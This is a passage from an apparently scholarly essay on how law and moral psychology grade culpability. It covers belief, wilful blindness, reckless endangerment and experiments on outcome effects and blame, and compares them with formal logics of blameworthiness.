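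Parliament has sometimes avoided the difficulty by using the word "believes" in statutes. The Court of Appeal's *S & H v R* (2011) concerned two people accused of supplying drug dealers with chemicals for diluting drugs. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, someone who assists crime can be guilty if they believe that one or more of several offences will take place, even if they have no belief about which and none takes place. The Act therefore covers the pattern that made threshold belief awkward for the nurse with 19 patients. A supplier with 19 customers, each independently 10% likely to use the chemicals illegally, would believe that somebody will offend but not that any particular customer will, and this seems to meet the Act's requirement for belief.

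### Choosing not to find out

Charles Jewell drove a car from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. A stranger in a Tijuana bar had offered him $100 to drive the car across the border. Jewell knew about the compartment but testified that he did not know what was in it. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict him even if he was unaware of the marijuana, provided that his ignorance came entirely from a "conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth". The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction by nine votes to four in *United States v. Jewell* (1976). The majority reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge, and that people ordinarily say they know things without being absolutely certain of them.

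Anthony Kennedy, dissenting, accepted section 2.02(7) as a definition of knowledge but objected that the jury had not heard it. The instruction left out the requirement that the defendant be aware of a high probability and the exception for a defendant who actually believed otherwise, and it allowed a conviction for true ignorance. A child whose mother gives him a wrapped present in Mexico may deliberately take it home without finding out what is inside, but he is innocent unless he is aware that it probably contains drugs.

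The current jury instruction, the Ninth Circuit's *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, answers Kennedy's first two objections. It requires that the defendant was aware of a high probability that drugs were present and deliberately avoided learning the truth. It excludes defendants who actually believed there were no drugs or were merely careless. Awareness of a high probability is not enough on its own. In *United States v. Aguilar*, where the government had proposed an instruction based only on high probability, the Ninth Circuit described *Jewell* as an exception for people who become suspicious and then deliberately fail to inquire.

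The U.S. Supreme Court (2011) adopted a similar test in *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a civil patent case. Pentalpha had copied SEB's deep fryer from a model sold overseas, where products usually carry no US patent markings. It then asked a lawyer whether it could sell its version, but did not tell him it was a copy. The court held that a person is wilfully blind if he believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Indifference to a known risk is not enough.

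Kennedy, by then a Supreme Court justice, dissented again, writing that "[w]illful blindness is not knowledge". He noted that a person can think a fact highly probable and still conclude that it is false. The court's two conditions do not include the Code's exception for such people.

He seems right that the doctrine extends the meaning of "know". It also treats people with the same information differently. Suppose two couriers are each 90% sure that their cars contain drugs. One had no chance to look, and the other had the keys to the compartment but chose not to use them. Both know about the drugs under section 2.02(7), but only the second is wilfully blind under the Supreme Court's test. His refusal to look may reflect worse on him, but it did not make him any more aware of the drugs.

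Some statutes criminalise people who never suspected anything. In *R v Lane* (2018), two defendants faced trial for sending money abroad with "reasonable cause to suspect" that terrorists might use it. *Saik* had treated a similar phrase as requiring actual suspicion, but the UK Supreme Court held that *Saik* had not set a universal rule, as Card and Molloy (2018) explain in *Card, Cross & Jones Criminal Law*. According to the Law Gazette's *Is it right to criminalise those who carelessly but unintentionally fund terrorism?*, the jury considers what information the defendants had and decides whether it would have made a reasonable person suspicious. The test therefore uses the probability which that information supported, even if the defendants' own estimate was different or would have changed had they inquired further.

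### Danger without harm

Alice drives home drunk without injuring anyone, but many American states have a general offence for people who create danger. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §§707-713 and 707-714* explains that Hawaii took this approach from the Model Penal Code, replacing laws that each covered a particular danger. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Recklessly endangering another person* makes it a misdemeanour to engage recklessly in conduct that "places or may place" someone else in danger of death or serious injury.

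New York divides reckless endangerment into two degrees. The lower degree, a misdemeanour, requires a "substantial risk of serious physical injury" (Public.Law, *N.Y. Penal Law Section 120.20*). The higher degree, a felony, requires a "grave risk of death" and circumstances that show a "depraved indifference to human life" (New York State Senate, *Reckless endangerment in the first degree*). Like these offences, Gladyshev and colleagues' threshold definition does not require harm, but a single threshold cannot reflect both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

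New York's offences also require both that the conduct create the risk and that the person be aware of it, and either can be present without the other. A nurse who thinks one vial in a thousand is poisoned, when half of them are, creates a grave risk without being aware of it. If she instead thinks half are poisoned when all are harmless, she disregards a risk that does not exist. She may then escape liability altogether, because English law, at least, would not treat her recklessness as an attempt either. This is perhaps the clearest case of someone acting very badly with no obvious criminal charge to answer.

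### Which formal condition fits?

The nearest formal equivalents are these:

| Legal category | Nearest formal condition | What the condition leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge in *Saik* | The fact, plus belief in it | How sure the person must be |
| Knowledge of a fact, section 2.02(7) | The fact, plus threshold belief | The exception for actual belief |
| Knowledge of a result | The result, plus threshold belief close to 1 | An exact threshold |
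| Attempt in *Shivpuri* | Belief, whether true or false | Intention, and an act beyond preparation |
| Recklessness | The agent's own probability of harm | Whether the risk was justified, and how far the agent fell short |
| Negligence; reasonable cause to suspect | The probability the agent should have had | For negligence, the same two judgments |
| Wilful blindness | Threshold belief | Deliberately avoiding the truth |

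No legal category matches knowledge as the logics define it, because none requires a defendant to have ruled out every state in which the fact is false. If one did, hardly anyone would be guilty. Full belief is also too strict, since it requires probability 1 and practical certainty falls short of that. Purpose has no equivalent among the logics' conditions because it depends on what the person wants.

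The Code's grades also do not depend on knowing how to prevent the harm. A person is liable for an omission only if she had a legal duty to act and was "physically capable" of the act. The doctor who cannot tell the antidote from the water is physically capable of giving the antidote, so her ignorance does not automatically excuse her for giving neither. The driver who slowed down although she was 99% sure that the truck was slow is not blamable in Naumov and Tao's logic, but under the Code she is very probably reckless, because she consciously took the much greater risk.

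## Do people blame by belief, knowledge or outcome?

The *Model Penal Code* assumes that ordinary people can tell its four grades apart and would punish them in the same order. Theorists of responsibility also rely on people's judgments whenever they test a definition against a case. Naumov and Tao do this when they doubt that a court would hold the driver responsible for hitting the slow truck. Psychologists have tested some of these assumptions with short stories that vary what an agent believes, what happens, or both.

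### Sugar or poison

Tsoi (2018) explains the usual design with a character called Grace, who puts powder in a friend's coffee. Depending on the version, she believes the powder is sugar or poison, and it is actually sugar or poison. Young, Cushman, Hauser and Saxe (2007), in *The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind and moral judgment*, paired each belief with each outcome in this way.

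The formal definitions give different results for Grace. Suppose she is certain of her beliefs, the poison is sure to kill, nobody can intervene, and she could have omitted the powder without giving anything up.

| | Naumov and Tao: blamable for a death? | Act and belief: [α]φ ∧ B[α]φ | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks it is poison, and it is | yes | true | 1 |
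| Thinks it is poison, but it is sugar | no | false | 1 |
| Thinks it is sugar, but it is poison | yes | false | 0 |
| Thinks it is sugar, and it is | no | false | 0 |

Naumov and Tao's definition makes her blamable for the accidental poisoning because leaving the powder out was sure to prevent it.

Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, measured how much each factor matters. He wrote eight versions of each of eight stories, varying whether the agent believed the act would cause harm, whether the agent wanted the harm, and whether it happened. In one story, Jenny welds a piece of metal her partner is holding, and her partner either burns a hand or lets go in time. Each participant read one version of each story. Separate groups of 160 people rated how wrong the act was, how permissible it was, how much blame the agent deserved, or how much punishment. The table gives the share of the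 variation in average ratings that each factor explained.

| | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

A factor's share depends on the square of the difference it makes to the ratings. Believing that harm would follow therefore changed blame ratings about 1.5 times (√(50/22)) as much as whether harm occurred, and wrongness ratings about 4.5 times as much. The effects on blame roughly added up, so people blamed an agent who expected harm that didn't happen more than one who caused harm by accident, even if the first agent had not wanted the harm. They also blamed agents a little for pure accidents.

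None of the three definitions gives this order. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure comes closest and fits judgments of wrongness well, but it leaves out the outcome. Naumov and Tao's definition ranks accidents above failed attempts. They could reply that it is about blame for a death, and a failed attempt causes no death. Cushman asked how much blame the agent deserved but didn't specify what the blame was for.

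### When someone else does the damage

In another experiment, Cushman changed the stories in which the agent did no harm. In Jenny's story, her partner now lets go of the metal but then picks up another hot piece and gets burned. People assigned these agents much less blame and punishment than when nobody got hurt. Whether the agent caused the harm now explained 56% of the variation in blame, and belief explained 25%. People also judged the actions slightly less wrong, but belief still explained most of the variation in those judgments.

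Cushman explains this by two processes of judgment that run at once. In one, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from an act and examine the state of mind behind it. If there is a harm and Jenny did not cause it, the first process leads people to clear her. If there is no harm, the first process doesn't start, and people judge her by her state of mind.

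If someone else kills the patient an hour later, the poisoner whose vial was harmless should then get less blame than if the patient had lived. The definitions do not predict this, and it seems wrong, since what a stranger does later has no bearing on what she did. The pattern needs a psychological explanation, but it is better left out of a theory of who deserves blame.

### Two mothers

Most such experiments show each person only one outcome. Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, also let people compare two outcomes. Anna leaves her two-year-old son beside a full bath for five minutes while she answers the phone, and he drowns. Beth does the same and finds her son safe where she left him.

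Among 196 people who each read about only one of the mothers, those who read about Anna judged her more harshly than the rest judged the other mother. Another 95 people read about both. The table gives the effect of the drowning in standard deviations, and the proportion of those 95 who rated both mothers the same.

| | Effect, one mother each | Effect, both mothers | Rated them equally |
|---|---|---|---|
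| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

When Kneer and Machery asked another 89 people directly, 87% agreed that Anna was just as blameworthy as Beth, but only 52% agreed that she deserved just as much punishment. So judgments of blame resembled judgments of wrongness here, whereas in Cushman's experiments they resembled judgments of punishment. The wording may explain some of the difference, because Cushman asked about "blame" and Kneer and Machery asked how "blameworthy" the mothers were.

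Kneer and Machery conclude that the puzzle of moral luck does not arise, because most people do not think Anna is more to blame. But they asked how blameworthy each mother was *for leaving her son alone*, which both had done. Someone who also blames Anna, but not Beth, for a death could still rate them equally. The result fits Zimmerman's view that luck does not affect how much blame people deserve, but it does not test his claim that luck affects what they are to blame for.

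### Did the risk look bigger afterwards?

Kneer and Machery then investigated why people who see only one case are harsher after a bad outcome. They asked 566 people about one mother each. Those who read about the drowning put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% for those who read about the safe child. The drowning group also agreed more strongly that the mother *should have* believed an accident was likely (5.7 compared with 5.2 on a seven-point scale). But the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they thought she knew or believed that an accident would happen or was likely.

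The drowning therefore changed people's view of what the mother's probability estimate should have been, but not their view of what it was. In the Code's terms, it made her seem more negligent but no more reckless.

Another possible explanation depends on knowledge being factive, meaning that people can only know what is true. Young (2011) points out that the unlucky Grace both poisons her friend and has a false belief about the powder, so experiments have usually confounded the bad outcome with the false belief. Likewise, Beth may have known that her son would stay where he was, but Anna cannot have known this about her son, because he did not stay. Kneer and Machery set a version of this idea aside, partly because their participants' ratings of knowledge did not differ. However, they asked only whether the mother knew that there *would* be an accident or that one was likely, not whether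 she knew that her son would be safe. People may therefore still have blamed Beth less because she was right.

Kneer and Skoczeń (2023), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, ran ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 people. In the main story, a strawberry farmer houses her pickers near a river and spends the money for flood barriers on new kitchens. Either the river stays low, or a flood kills a worker and his two children. Among 169 people who each read one version, the flood raised blame by 0.70 standard deviations and punishment by 1.18. Three remedies had different effects:

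- Asking people to estimate the risk before they learned the outcome made no significant difference.
- Showing people both possible endings, and then saying which one happened, roughly halved the effect on blame and cut the effect on punishment by almost two thirds.
- Adding an expert witness who put the chance of a flood at 5% removed any significant effect on the perceived risk and on negligence. The effect on blame fell to 0.38 and the effect on punishment to 0.63.

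A second story, about a man who speeds through an intersection to test his car, gave much the same results.

Kneer and Skoczeń regard the change in perceived risk as a bias, because most people give the two cases roughly equal probabilities when they see them side by side. This argument is weaker than it looks, because good reasoning can also produce different answers for single cases and equal answers for pairs. Suppose a reader thinks the chance of a flood was either 0.2 or 0.8, with both equally likely. Her estimate of the risk is then 0.5. If she learns only that there was a flood, her estimate should rise to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If she learns only that there was none, it should fall to 0.32. If she reads about two farms with the same risk, one flooded and one dry, the two results cancel out and she should put both at 0.5.

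Even so, a reader who reasons well about the risk can misjudge whether the farmer was negligent. Negligence depends on what she should have believed before the flood, given the information she had then, which did not include the flood. Kneer and Machery make this point about their own results.

The effect on blame that remained after the expert's testimony is harder to interpret. It may show that people give the outcome itself some weight. But more than half of the participants still put the risk above 5%, so hindsight may explain part of the effect.

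In *They should have known better*, Nobes and Martin (2022) asked 341 people about a driver and found a similar division between blame and punishment. Negligence strongly affected all the participants' judgments. The outcome had only a slight effect on blame, mostly because it changed how negligent the driver seemed. Most chose a severe punishment only if the driver was negligent and the outcome was bad. The review *Mental states* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that people judge wrongness mainly by states of mind, and that outcomes can change what people infer about an agent's mind.

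### Knowing or reckless?

Shen, Hoffman and colleagues (2011), in *Sorting Guilty Minds*, tested whether lay people can sort states of mind into the Code's grades. Their stories about a man called John stated what was in his mind. In one set, described in the ABA Journal's *Jurors Confuse Knowing and Reckless Conduct, Study Finds*, he drops wooden planks on a bike trail. The versions range from one in which he plans to injure noisy cyclists to one in which a gust of wind tears the planks from his hands.

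The results largely supported the Code, except that people had trouble telling knowing conduct from reckless conduct. Shen and colleagues suggested better jury instructions, new definitions, or dropping the distinction, perhaps only in homicide cases, where it can greatly affect the sentence. A follow-up, *The Language of Mens Rea* (Ginther and colleagues, 2014), reported that the earlier participants had "profound difficulty" with some categories, especially recklessness, and tested how much the wording of the definitions matters. Jurors in a real trial also have to work out what the defendant was thinking, which *Decoding Guilty Minds* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2018) examines.

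People unsurprisingly have the most trouble with the boundary between knowledge and recklessness, since a knowing John and a reckless John both notice the danger and differ mainly in how likely they think an injury is. People may find it hard to say where a "substantial" risk becomes a practical certainty because there is no natural place to draw the line. If so, the finding supports measures that rise smoothly with how likely the agent thinks the outcome is, rather than definitions with a threshold.

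### Twenty per cent, fifty per cent or certain

*Father, don't forgive them, for they could have known what they're doing* (Kirfel, Bunk and colleagues, 2023) tests a further prediction of these measures. In one of its stories, Taylor runs a company that is about to launch a fertiliser, and a new study shows that the product kills wildlife. Taylor reads a research report that either describes this result, leaves the study out, or mentions the study without its result. In the last case, Taylor either looks the study up or decides not to. Taylor then approves the launch, and the fertiliser kills wildlife.

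In the first experiment, 201 people rated how responsible Taylor was for the harm, and how likely Taylor had thought it was. In the second, 395 people did the same, but the story now gave Taylor's own estimate of the probability. It was 100% if Taylor knew about the result, and otherwise 20% for half of the participants and 50% for the other half. The average ratings below, out of 10, follow from the published statistical estimates.

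| | Responsibility, first experiment | Perceived belief, first experiment | Responsibility, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report left the study out | 6.2 | 2.4 | 7.6 |
| Chose not to look | 7.9 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| Knew the result | 9.4 | 8.8 | 9.2 |

On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, with costs held fixed, Taylor should be two and a half times as blameworthy at 50% as at 20%. Participants rated Taylor's belief higher at 50%, so they noticed the difference, but they did not hold Taylor clearly more responsible. This fits the simpler condition, met at both probabilities, that the harm occurred and the agent had an option that the agent thought was less likely to cause it.

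The evidence against the graded measure is not very strong, though. No participant saw both the 20% and the 50% versions, and Kneer and Machery's cases about mothers show that a direct comparison can change people's answers a lot. The ratings were also close to the top of the scale. And the question was about responsibility, which people may treat as all-or-nothing even if they think blame comes in degrees.

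### Choosing not to look

Participants in the table judged deliberate ignorance less culpable than knowledge but more culpable than innocent ignorance, whereas the majority in *United States v. Jewell* considered it as culpable as knowledge. Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2025) describe the participants' ranking as the usual finding in *A framework for blaming willful ignorance*.

People hold someone who refuses to look more responsible partly because they suspect that person already has a good idea of the truth. In the first experiment, they thought the Taylor who chose not to look had expected more harm than the one whose report left the study out. When the second experiment fixed Taylor's estimate of the harm, the gap in responsibility fell from 1.7 points to 0.9. Participants also thought the Taylor who chose not to look would have been more likely to launch the product anyway. In a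 third experiment, stating whether Taylor would have done so reduced the gap further.

A measure that uses only the agent's probabilities at the moment of launch cannot explain the remaining gap. One that treats looking as an earlier choice could explain some of it, because looking up a study takes little effort and may prevent a great deal of harm. Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan report that people blame wilfully ignorant agents less when the information is harder to get, which fits an expected-value test for inquiry. None of these measures of blame includes what Taylor cares about, which people learn from what Taylor *would have done*.

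### Is knowledge easier to see than belief?

People blame the agents in Cushman's cases of failed attempts, who cannot have known that they were causing harm because they were not causing any. People may still think about knowledge before belief, however. In *Knowledge before belief*, Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues (2021) reviewed evidence from several fields and concluded that attributing knowledge is more basic than attributing belief. Nonhuman primates seem to keep track of what others know but not of what they believe, children attribute knowledge at a younger age than belief, and adults attribute it faster. This knowledge is factive and amounts to more than true belief.

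Rakoczy and Proft (2022) answer the title question of *Knowledge before belief ascription?* with "yes and no", depending on what one counts as knowledge. In *Knowledge First*, Antilici discusses a philosophical argument about this order that goes back to a footnote by Williamson. If the concept of knowledge contained the concept of belief, the argument goes, children should acquire the concept of belief first, but they seem not to.

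None of this shows that blame depends on knowledge. People could notice quickly whether Grace knew about the poison and still blame her for what she believed. An experiment that separates knowledge from belief would need agents who cause harm with a belief that is true only by luck, like the courier who trusts an unfounded rumour about his suitcase. Cushman's stories include no such agents. Even a clear result in favour of knowledge would not support the knowledge operator of S5, which is much stricter than everyday knowledge.

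### From what people think to who deserves blame

Different judgments favour different definitions:

| Judgment | Closest formal condition |
|---|---|
| Wrongness | The agent's own probability of harm, whether or not harm occurs |
| Blame, seeing one case | The probability the agent should have had, plus some weight for the outcome |
| Blame, comparing two cases | The same, without the outcome |
| Punishment | Harm that occurred, together with negligence |
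| Responsibility at a stated probability | Harm that occurred, and an option the agent thought less likely to cause it |

A theory that only describes how people ordinarily judge blame has to fit these results, but a theory of who *deserves* blame does not, since most people could be wrong. If 87% of people think that Anna and Beth are equally blameworthy, someone who believes in outcome luck can say that the other 13% are right.

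Experiments can still weaken an argument that relies on an intuition by showing where the intuition comes from. If we blame the farmer more after the flood only because we now overestimate what she could have foreseen, our harsher judgment is not evidence that outcomes matter in themselves. But calling that judgment a mistake assumes that she should be judged by the risk as it looked before the flood, which is an ethical claim. Similarly, people who hold Taylor equally responsible at 20% and at 50% may be overlooking a difference that matters, or they may be right that the difference is irrelevant.
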